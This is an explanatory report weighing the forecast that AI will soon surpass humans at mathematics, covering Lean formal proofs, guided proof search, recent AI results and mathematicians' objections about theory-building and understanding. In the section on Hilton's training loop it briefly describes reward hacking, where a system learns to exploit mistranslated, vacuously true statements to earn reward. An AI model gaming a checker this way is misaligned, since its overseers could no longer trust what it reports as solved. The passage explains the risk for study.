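# Whether AI will soon surpass humans at mathematics, and what the forecast assumes

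## What the question means

Mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes and other abstract structures through proof. For most of the computer age, people used machines to calculate but came up with the ideas themselves. In December 2023 the computer scientist Jules Jacobs argued that AI should soon overtake people at mathematics because human minds are badly suited to it and machine search is well suited. AI systems have since settled several of the most famous open problems. It is now possible to judge his forecast and, separately, his reasons for it, since a forecast can come true for other reasons.

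### What mathematicians do

The sums of the first few odd numbers follow a pattern: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Each sum is a square number. Someone who notices this can ask whether the pattern ever breaks. Stating the question exactly takes definitions (an odd number is one more than twice a whole number, and a square is a whole number multiplied by itself). The claim is then that the first n odd numbers add up to n², whatever n is. Trying a million cases would not settle the question, because the next one might fail, so the claim needs a proof. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So whenever the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next. Since it holds for n = 1, it holds for every n.

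That argument proves the claim, but a reader can check every line and still wonder why squares come into it. A picture of dots explains why. Adding a border along two adjacent sides of an n-by-n square takes n dots for each side and one for the corner, and these 2n + 1 dots complete the next larger square. A mathematician might then ask about sums of squares or cubes, find that one method (looking at the differences between successive totals) handles them all, and develop it into a small general theory with its own definitions and theorems, called the calculus of finite differences.

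In this report, proof-finding means producing a correct proof or disproof of a statement that someone has already posed. Theory-building means making the definitions, questions and general frameworks within which mathematicians state and prove things. The mathematician Terence Tao holds that theory-building matters at least as much as problem solving. His essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, also describes what happens after someone finds a proof. Somebody has to verify it and write it up readably, and other mathematicians have to absorb it. If the result matters enough, textbook authors eventually restate it in its natural generality with a better proof.

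### Proofs that a computer can check

Proofs in journals leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so a computer program can check it. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that people normally use software. Mathematicians' favourite program for this is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can cite.

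A very small Lean theorem, adapted from Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, looks like this:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement, 2 = 2, follows the colon. The proof follows "by" and is a single word here, short for "reflexivity", the rule that everything equals itself.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who types this into Lean using its "natural numbers" and forgets the word "positive" has written something false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement but not any proof of it. An expert would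 spot this mistake immediately, but other statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. AI now does much of the translating from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and is 13 million lines long.

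### How machines look for proofs

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Its developers show it an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Further training can get it to reason through a problem at length before answering.

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards whatever scores well. Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, describes how this worked in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof made several attempts at each question in a large bank, an automatic grader marked them, and AlphaProof then trained on the correct answers. It improved without anyone showing it human solutions.

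Search is the other ingredient. At each point in an attempted proof there are many possible next steps, and their number is called the branching factor. If it is ten and the proof is twenty steps long, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try, which would take a computer trying a billion per second about 3,000 years. In guided search, a trained model discards some of the options at each step. If it keeps only two of the ten, the effective branching factor is two and about a million sequences remain. The same computer can try them all in a thousandth of a second, and will find the proof provided the model never discards a step that was needed.

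Systems that draw on these techniques have improved very quickly. In 2024 DeepMind's best could solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed on 4 December (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). Of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a Taiwanese survey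 by 陳, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (2026), listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem as still open. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are specialists who worry about where this is going, but their *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) still calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems".

### What "surpass" could mean

Whether that amounts to surpassing humans depends on what the claim is, and people who disagree about it are often making different claims. Tao offers a template: some AI tools will soon manage some research-level tasks in some fields, at some cost, under some amount of human supervision, with some success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality. The claim can be modest or enormous, depending on how each "some" is specified.

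The question doesn't specify cost, which can vary widely. Tao cites First Proof, an independent test that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. Expert referees accepted a solution from at least one system for seven of the ten, and computing cost tens or hundreds of dollars per problem. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026). Supervision varies just as much. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Of these unspecified conditions, the success rate has the poorest public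 evidence, because companies announce what worked and often don't disclose the number of attempts.

The template doesn't specify which people AI would have to surpass. They could be a typical mathematician, the best one alive, the whole profession combined, or a mathematician with access to the same AI system.

At the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora asked whether there would be a superhuman AI mathematician. His standard, in Skuse's report, is a model that over time proves "strictly more than the set of theorems humans have proven". Mols (2025) also wrote up the talk, in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician*. Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, sets a more demanding standard. The system must return a formal proof or disproof of a given problem within a couple of hours, so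 long as a human mathematician could have found an informal one in, say, ten years. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, a published conversation between the two mathematicians, propose the "Solved Axiom", that AI alone can solve whatever a human and AI can solve together. They adopt it for the sake of argument, and both deny that it is true today. The broadest definition is that AI is better than people at every mathematical task, including theory-building and explanation. Koberda comes close to this when extending the axiom to an AI that explains its work better than any person could, poses better questions and runs its own research programme.

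| | Arora | Hilton | Koberda and Kontorovich | Every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Proving theorems | Proving or disproving a given statement | Solving problems | All, from posing questions to explaining answers |
| Fields | Not stated | All | All | All |
| Time and cost | No limit | A couple of hours; cost not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human supervision | None | None | None | None |
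| Success rate | Imperfect, but better than humans | Everything within a mathematician's ten-year reach | Everything within the joint team's reach | Better than people at each task |
| Quality | Correct | Formally correct | Not stated | Clearer and more fruitful than human work |
| Compared with | All theorems proved by humans so far | A mathematician with ten years | A human working with AI | The best people at each task |

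Arora's phrase "strictly more than the set" suggests that the system must be able to prove everything humans have proved and something else besides. If the standard only counted theorems, it would be far too easy, because a program could meet it by printing 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. To show that a system meets the stricter standard, one would test it on a wide sample of human theorems and then point to new ones it has proved. A model that has read the published proofs may be repeating them from memory, so the sample has to come from results that have never been online, as First Proof's did. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no machine can settle every mathematical question, but to meet this standard a machine only has to settle more of them than people have.

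Solving famous problems is weaker evidence that a system meets Hilton's definition than it seems, because nobody knows whether a person would have solved them in another ten years. A better test is to give the system theorems that mathematicians recently proved after years of effort, withhold the proofs, and record which ones it fails to prove within two hours. Even a small but steady number of failures would refute the claim, however impressive the successes were. A system that passed could still be useless at choosing problems. One reader made roughly this point in a comment on Hilton's post, reporting that some mathematicians see the bottleneck in the question "what do you want to prove?"

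Testing the Solved Axiom would require a controlled trial in which an AI system alone and experts working with the same system attempt the same problems on equal computing budgets, to see whether any problems are solved only by the experts' teams. The trial's designer would have to set the budget, because the axiom doesn't mention one. Kontorovich recalls a similar arrangement in chess, the "centaur" tournaments between teams of one human and one computer. Computers eventually became so strong that a human who overrode the computer's recommended move tended to lose the game. The axiom's standard is stricter than matching every human working alone. An AI that matches every joint team also matches every human working alone, because a team can let its human do all the work, but an AI could beat every unaided mathematician and still do better with a mathematician's help.

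Nobody has a checker for the last and broadest definition. Explanation is the easier part to test. One could give mathematicians either an AI's account of a difficult result or a human expert's, without telling them which, and then ask them to lecture on it and take questions. Theory-building takes longer to judge, because the evidence for a good mathematical definition is that other people adopt it, which can take years. One case to watch is the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof Alpöge released as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof came without a conventional paper. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), expects reaching "rigorous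 human understanding" to be arduous. It will be evidence that the broadest definition is within reach if number theorists learn the idea of the proof from an account that an AI system wrote unaided, and evidence against if people have to work the idea out for themselves.

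## The case that AI will soon surpass humans

Jacobs's *How good are humans at mathematics?* appeared on 15 December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. Jacobs thought that language models could not yet do mathematics. He still expected AI to become better at it than people "in the near future", on five grounds:

1. Humans are barely intelligent enough to create a technological civilisation.
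2. Human brains fall far short of what the laws of physics allow.
3. Evolution did not optimise humans for mathematics.
4. Mathematics is a game with well-defined rules, which suits computers very well.
5. Language models are impressively good at "pure intuition", and intuition can steer a search for proofs.

### Why humans might be bad at mathematics

Humans should be close to the minimum ability needed to build a civilisation, because evolution is slow and civilisation, once it starts, is very fast. The first species to cross the threshold will build a civilisation before it can evolve much further. Chimpanzees use sticks to get ants out of anthills, but Jacobs doubts they would get much further in a billion years if they stopped evolving. *Homo erectus*, which had stone tools and fire, might have built a civilisation in ten million years. *Homo sapiens* needed hundreds of thousands. Jacobs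 suggests that a group of five-year-olds, left on a Mars with plenty of plants and animals, might take another couple of hundred thousand years to start one.

Jacobs's argument from physics starts with whales, whose brains are about six times the size of ours. People with brains that big, and with the evolutionary pressure to use them, would presumably be cleverer than we are. Physics also seems to allow neurons that fire a hundred times faster than ours, since transistors switch a billion times faster. Mathematics did little for our ancestors' survival, and people can do it only because more useful skills, such as recognising patterns, happen to help. Jacobs thinks the same brains would be much better at mathematics if evolution had selected for it.

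Newman (2025) argues in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that the better human brains suit a task, the harder it is for AI to catch up. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, while a cheap smartphone can multiply more such pairs in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess suits people better because it rewards judgement as well as calculation. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and still lost one of the six games. Stockfish, a free program, would now easily beat any human while running on a laptop. It combines fast search with a neural network that supplies some of the judgement. Newman doubts that the human brain suits most modern work, including research, any better than it suits chess.

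### Why machines might be good at it

Jacobs also uses chess as a model for how a machine could do mathematics. The rules of chess are exact, so a program can explore possible moves, play millions of games and use the results to train a neural network that evaluates positions. The rules of proof are exact too, and programs such as Lean and Coq apply them mechanically. In principle, a computer could eventually prove any provable theorem by brute force, generating every string of symbols, shortest first, and using Lean to check whether each one is a proof. This is impractical because 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, while the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

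GPT-4 wrote fluent prose one word at a time, without any explicit search. Jacobs blamed its failure at mathematics on its training, because it had seen relatively little mathematics and nobody had trained it on the subject the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. He thought the model didn't need to be very clever, as long as it could guess the next proof step well enough to reduce the effective branching factor to something a computer could handle.

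### The argument from checkable answers

Jacob Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* reaches a similar forecast without assuming anything about human minds. Software can check mathematical work because some problems have a single correct answer and a formal proof is either valid or invalid. In other fields where automatic checking is easy, such as board games and video games, researchers produced superhuman AI with relatively little effort. Nobody has a comparable way to check how well an AI runs a small business, and Hilton found AI's progress there unimpressive. One reader replied that an AI can also abandon a bad proof and try again without doing any harm, which is rarely possible with work in the outside world.

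Daniel Reeves proposes a general rule in *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* (2025): AI will beat humans at any task with sufficiently clear success criteria. This is too simple, because clear criteria let software recognise a success, but the system has to produce one first. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same mark and training has nothing to reinforce. Programs that learn board games avoid this by playing against themselves. Their opponent is always about as strong as they are, so they have both wins and losses to learn from.

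The undated essay *A prediction on AI and mathematics* predicts superhuman AI mathematicians within ten years because pure mathematics offers "almost unlimited self-play". This argument is missing a step. Open problems do not adjust in difficulty to the system attempting them, so a person or program has to supply problems at the right level.

Hilton thought that automatic problem generation was one of two missing ingredients. The problems would have to be varied enough to cover most of the mathematics that people care about, and graded in small enough steps for a system to progress from one level to the next. A fixed collection of human problems and solutions would not be enough, because developers must be able to verify solutions that no human could have produced if they are to train a system beyond human ability.

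The other ingredient was reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into formal language. Suppose a generator writes a hard problem about whole numbers between 3 and 500, and a translation error changes this to numbers both less than 3 and greater than 500. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is automatically true, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Reinforcement learning would reward the system for this, and the system could get better at exploiting bad translations instead of at mathematics, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Hilton regarded the translation itself as basically a coding problem. People find it hard largely because it is laborious, which is much less of an obstacle for a machine.

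With both ingredients, a training loop can run without anyone knowing the answers. One model writes problems and translates them into Lean, and another trains on them much as AlphaProof did, with Lean checking its proofs. As the system improves, the first model writes harder problems. Hilton thought this was achievable without enormous expense. He also noted that in four years AI had gone from struggling with primary-school problems to a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He expected fairly steady improvement from there, and his forecast did not rely on AI speeding up AI research.

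Another reader doubted that the translation was necessary, since human mathematicians have mostly improved by checking each other's informal proofs and AI could perhaps learn to do the same. Hilton agreed that this was possible, and that formal proof had probably not driven the latest Olympiad results, but he thought machine-learning systems were less robust than people by default. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) supports his caution with the remark that verifying something is often no easier than generating it. An expert can take months to referee a long informal argument, while checking a formal proof is routine computation. Hilton's comparison with games is therefore most convincing where the translation works.

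### Where Jacobs's argument has gaps

The hundreds of thousands of years before civilisation show that humans are barely intelligent enough for it only if a lack of intelligence caused the delay. Jacobs himself says that a species also needs hands, cooperation and the right random circumstances. If our ancestors were waiting for, say, a climate that suited farming, a much cleverer species might have waited just as long. His argument is also about the species as a whole, whereas research mathematicians are a small and unusual minority with more than two thousand years of written results to draw on. Arora's standard for a superhuman AI mathematician counts every theorem humans have proved, so it compares the machine with all of those people together.

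The argument from physics shows that better minds than ours are possible, but not that anyone knows how to build one. Electronic circuits have switched faster than neurons fire since the 1940s, and for decades this speed made computers superb at calculation while they remained poor at mathematics.

The forecast that AI will soon overtake people depends entirely on language models for its timing, because only their arrival was new. Human evolution can't explain the timing, since what it left us with was the same in 1950 as in 2023.

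The premises about human minds do have a use in the argument, though it is a smaller one than their prominence suggests. They lower the bar. If people are very bad at finding proofs, then a mediocre guide attached to a fast computer might already be better. If people are close to the best that any guide could be, even an excellent one might only match them. In neither case do the premises say how good the guide will be. To get from Jacobs's five premises to his conclusion, one has to add at least four more:

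- Where humans are weak at a task, machines will have the advantage.
- Developers can train a good enough guide at a cost that somebody will bear.
- They will do it soon.
- Finding proofs is what counts as doing mathematics.

### From human weakness to machine advantage

People may be bad at finding proofs simply because proofs are hard to find, for computers as well as for people. Both are also bad at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year. Long multiplication is different because people had already worked out a short, reliable procedure, and a computer only had to carry it out quickly. The school method multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers using a million one-digit multiplications and some addition, but nobody has a comparably short procedure for finding proofs.

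Jacobs's complaint about bad design also applies to the machines. In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published later in 2025, Newman writes that evolution "would laugh" at the crude algorithms used to train neural networks. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours by then and were still working up to motorways and snow. Newman is less dismissive of the amount of data and computing power that goes into training a single model, which may make up for the crude methods. If humans and AI are both badly designed, listing the faults of one can't settle which will be better at mathematics.

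Newman's idea works better as a tendency than as a law. Other things being equal, machines should overtake people earliest at the tasks evolution prepared us for least. Hilton's argument doesn't depend on this idea, and would work just as well if evolution had adapted humans for mathematics, as long as automatic marking could still train a machine to do better.

### A good enough guide, at a bearable cost

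Halving the number of steps at which the guide leaves a choice open can make an infeasible search feasible. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and the guide usually identifies the right next step but sometimes only narrows it to two. If that happens at one step in twenty, there are 50 such choices and 2⁵⁰ possible sequences, which a computer trying a billion per second could get through in 13 days. If it happens at one step in ten, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the same computer would need about 40 trillion years.

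Real systems can do better than this by recognising dead ends early, or by proposing a whole intermediate result instead of a single step. Even so, the example shows why Jacobs can't rely on a "reasonably good" guide. Guides that are right 90% and 95% of the time would both seem reasonably good, but in this example only the second is useful. GPT-4's fluency in English gave little indication of which kind of guide a language model would be. Jacobs had a plausible mechanism but could only hope it would perform well enough. Hilton's training loop goes further because it describes how the guide could keep improving.

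The cost of solving open problems with AI is also ambiguous. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten open problems, and estimated that the computing needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out that one should also count failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success. The cost per problem matters most to a mathematician deciding whether to use the model, but the forecast depends on whether a company will pay to train one, which it may do for reasons unrelated to proving theorems. Hilton thought AI companies had worked on mathematics mainly because it was tractable and because the research would bring them publicity and discoveries useful elsewhere.

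### How soon is soon?

Jacobs gives no date, which makes "the near future" hard to refute. His argument would have been no stronger or weaker if AI had taken fifty years to find a workable guide. *A prediction on AI and mathematics* openly says that the exact year depends on who invests how much time and money in what. A forecast of timing needs either a measured rate of progress or a list of the remaining obstacles with a rough estimate of how long each will take. Hilton supplies a bit of both, but his rate comes from four unusually good years, and he allowed that progress might slow for a while once developers had used up the problems with known answers.

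### Is finding proofs the same as doing mathematics?

*Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) reports that AI can often do in minutes what would have taken the author hours, yet makes the author only about 50% more productive. That is the gain one would expect if AI had eliminated a third of the work and left the rest unchanged. The work includes thinking up theorems, writing them down and reorganising everything to make it clearer, and AI was still bad at some of this.

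Understanding is harder to delegate to AI. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, the mathematician Emily Riehl says that mathematicians would be unsatisfied with an oracle that only revealed which theorems were true. They would still look for a proof that explained each result. She adds that the profession celebrates people for reproving old theorems almost as much as for proving new ones.

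In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games, and he always meant to return to a stronger version. OpenAI's model Astra proved that version, starting from where his paper left off. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes Yuen's reaction. He presumed the proof was correct because it came with a formal version in Lean, but he still couldn't see why anyone would have thought of trying that approach, or what else it might prove. Astra had finished the job if mathematics is finding proofs, but for Yuen much of the work remained.

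A supporter of the forecast can reply that AI will learn to do the rest too. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker (2026) expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the most creative living mathematicians, and probably much more so. He thinks the evidence is against the idea that human ingenuity is special and "inherently non-mechanical". He may be right, but neither Jacobs nor Hilton has given a reason to think so. Jacobs's guide chooses the next step in proving a statement that somebody has already chosen. Hilton's training loop depends on automatic marking, and Lean can't check whether a question is interesting or a definition is fruitful. Hilton avoids the difficulty by defining superhuman mathematics as proving or disproving the problems one is given, but Jacobs writes of doing mathematics "better than humans" without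 that limit.

### What evidence would test the premises

Archaeology can help to show what delayed civilisation. Cognitive science can measure how much of a mathematical argument people can hold in mind and how experts get around the limit. Theorems about how long proofs can be and how hard they are to find help determine whether mathematics suits computers as chess does. The best evidence about trained models as guides to a search comes from experiments that run the same search with and without one, and from how developers trained the systems that later solved open problems. Judging the cost requires knowing what developers spent on failures as well as successes. One can test the timing by comparing dated forecasts with what happened.

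If mathematicians adopt definitions and questions that came from AI, and learn from its proofs, that would be evidence of AI's ability in mathematics beyond finding proofs. Testing whether human weakness at a task explains AI's advantage requires comparing many tasks. If AI overtakes people just as quickly at tasks evolution did prepare them for, such as recognising faces or understanding speech, then being badly suited to mathematics does not explain why AI overtakes them at it.

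## Two views that limit or reject the forecast

Many mathematicians accept that AI is good at finding proofs but deny that it has surpassed people at mathematics. Some think its lead covers only part of the subject and rests on work that people did first. Others think mathematics exists to give people understanding, in which case a machine that only finds proofs isn't competing with them. New AI results can support or undermine the claim that AI leads in only part of mathematics, but they have much less bearing on the claim about understanding, which is mainly about what mathematics is for.

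### An uneven lead

Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, made the fullest case that AI's lead over humans would be uneven in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. AI systems had by then reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Litt thought the open problems they had solved were no harder than an Olympiad problem of medium difficulty.

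Litt saw the length of real projects as the biggest obstacle, because no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He came across one problem in a talk in 2016, got nowhere, kept it in the back of his mind and solved it in 2024 with the help of a result from 2023. Over such a period, a mathematician gets to know the objects by playing with examples and special cases, which Litt calls making friends with them. A model could look up the paper on Gestalten, a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze was developing. But Litt thought that gaining a human kind of familiarity with them would require developers to train a new model, which would make any problem about a new object extremely expensive.

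Willison (2025) reproduces a list of obstacles from Litt that also includes unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Both stem partly from how mathematicians write. They often begin with a simple plan, run into difficulties and find workarounds, and the published argument records the workarounds better than the plan. Litt tells his students how to think about an object, but they get the intuition only by working with it themselves. Papers contain little of this planning and intuition for a model to learn from, and a finished proof is much easier to reward than a promising way of looking at something.

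Litt also noticed that the three or four leading models tended to solve the same problems, while every problem in the benchmarks he was discussing had been solved by at least one person. He suggested thinking of AI as one more mathematician, with its own strengths and weaknesses. Some mathematicians publish in the top journals far more often than he does, yet he proves theorems that they haven't, because he thinks differently. Likewise, an AI better than any individual mathematician could still leave plenty for other mathematicians to do.

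By August 2026 Litt had more evidence of this. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) reports that three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a problem in probability, at almost the same time. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found their proofs. Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map with an inverse near every point must have an inverse overall. OpenAI then replicated the counterexample with an internal model, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results.

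Duplication is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies work on the same famous problems, and a counterexample is easier to find once people know one exists. Human mathematicians make simultaneous discoveries too. A fairer test would give several models the same long list of open problems and count how many each solved that the others didn't.

The lead also varied by field. Litt found models better than himself at proving inequalities, where they could write programs to explore the possibilities. He found them poor at algebraic geometry, where they mostly searched the literature for the statement, or something close to it, and added a step or two of reasoning. Models seemed furthest from solving problems that need new theory. He was waiting for signs such as an interesting new definition, a good conjecture and a technique with no obvious precursor.

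High benchmark scores did not persuade Litt, because the same question can test different things in a person and in a model. A person who doesn't know a useful intermediate result has to imagine that it might exist and then prove it, while a model that has absorbed the whole literature can recall it. Greg Burnham, one of the interviewers, offered some support from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard problems. Each problem has ratings for the background knowledge, laborious execution and creativity it requires. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background and execution, but the creativity rating made no difference. That fits Litt's explanation, but the same result could occur if the model found creative problems no harder than routine ones.

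### Building on other people's theories

Tao adds that AI owes its success in mathematics to theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries. AI companies train their models on the polished results. Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, gives a similar explanation for AI's success with famous problems. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he points out that people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and published a large stock of methods that AI can combine.

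Human mathematicians also depend on earlier work. Litt's 2024 theorem drew on two deep theories that he didn't create, but it is still his theorem. Relying on earlier work would limit AI only if AI could not develop new theory itself.

*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (Runge, 2026) describes what such a limit might look like. Runge accepts that AI systems have become better than the best people at proving and validating results. In Runge's account, a machine will gradually work out everything it can reach from what is already known, but some unexpected definitions and viewpoints may be beyond its reach. When a person finds one, it is added to the machine's knowledge, and the machine can then work out more.

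Runge also defines this territory mathematically. Take a machine M with a computing budget B, and a theorem T that people know but that the machine has never seen. Write p_M(T | B) for the probability that M proves T within the budget. For a chosen probability p, the machine's horizon is the set

H_M(B; p) = {T : p_M(T | B) ≥ p}.

If p is 0.9, the horizon contains the theorems that the machine would prove at least nine times in ten. If the machine's lead is uneven, some theorems that people could prove stay outside the horizon even when the budget is large. Litt's complaint about variety means that the horizons of different models overlap heavily. Runge hypothesizes that human contributions will still be needed. One could test this by checking whether the theorems outside the horizon keep having something in common, such as needing a definition that nobody had thought of before.

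### How far Litt has changed his mind

Litt no longer expects the unevenness to last. In February 2026 he thought he would lose a bet that AI could not produce top-quality papers by 2030, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and he conceded it that summer. He explained why in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He had wrongly imagined that a system able to write one paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, could write any of them. AI's best work still covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do, but AI had picked up some of the missing skills more easily than he expected, and its superhuman strengths made up for others.

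The substitution weakens Litt's original case more than the lost bet does. Lacking a human skill limits what AI can prove only if that skill is necessary, and Litt had found that some of the skills on his list weren't.

By September, Litt's position had moved further. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) takes as its premise that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. Litt still thought that AI "arguably" did worse than people at theory-building, asking questions and exposition. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a summary of a conversation from the same month, likewise describes models as struggling with intuition and the big picture. But Litt advised mathematicians against retreating to these skills, because AI improves much faster than universities adapt. His August talk included a scenario in which AI takes over theory-building and conjecture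 from 2029, though he said this was not a prediction.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky says that before this result, one could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That is harder to believe of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

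The contents of the proof determine whether the result also answers the doubts about theory-building. Litt had told Epoch AI that a proof would presumably involve objects and theories that didn't yet exist. If he was right, either Claude or the people guiding it built some theory, and the dispute over how much the humans contributed matters a great deal. Otherwise, the problem needed less new theory than he supposed. Mathematicians can't yet tell which is true, because the Lean proof is unreadable. Litt had foreseen this possibility when he imagined a "weird" Lean proof of some hard theorem, without comments, from which it would be very hard to extract a human argument.

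### Mathematics as human understanding

Even a complete lead for AI would not settle the matter for some mathematicians. They often cite William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In a 1994 essay, which Tao quotes, Thurston wrote that the measure of mathematicians' success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly", not whether they meet a quota of theorems.

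In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own work of a good theorem whose value can't come from the difficulty of its proof. The theorem, which he ranks as his second best, takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier.

Klainerman's more famous example concerns general formulas that solve equations using only arithmetic and roots. Such formulas exist for quadratic equations and for equations of the third and fourth degree. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that none exists for the fifth degree or above. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

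Litt sees proving a theorem as a test of understanding. Some conjectures matter less for their consequences than for the new understanding a proof would require. If so, a machine's proof is rather like an exam that someone else has answered perfectly for a student, who learns nothing from it.

Michael Harris, a mathematician writing in Boston Review, traces this complaint back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using 1,200 hours of computing. Nobody seriously doubted the proof, but the British mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that people could not understand an argument for themselves if part of it was hidden inside a computer. Harris also quotes Yuri Manin, who said a good proof "makes us wiser". Harris thinks the AI industry regards understanding as a vague human experience of no commercial value.

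He admits that philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is. Some say it is rationally reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and others say it is having the abilities needed to reason successfully. An AI system could conceivably meet either definition, so the objection is strongest if what matters is that *people* understand.

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, gives a reason why people are hard to remove from mathematics. Axioms determine what follows from them, but not which definitions to make or which questions to ask. He takes an example from the American mathematician Edward Huntington. In a system of logic whose basic operations are "and" and "not", one can define "a or b" as "not (not-a and not-b)". People chose to give this combination of symbols a name; nothing in the axioms singles it out.

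Their choices also reflect the limits of their minds. Venkatesh compares his solution of an Olympiad problem with AlphaProof's. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. Venkatesh looked at remainders after division by one prime number at a time, because most of school algebra, including division, still works with those remainders. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, and Venkatesh couldn't say why it chose that number.

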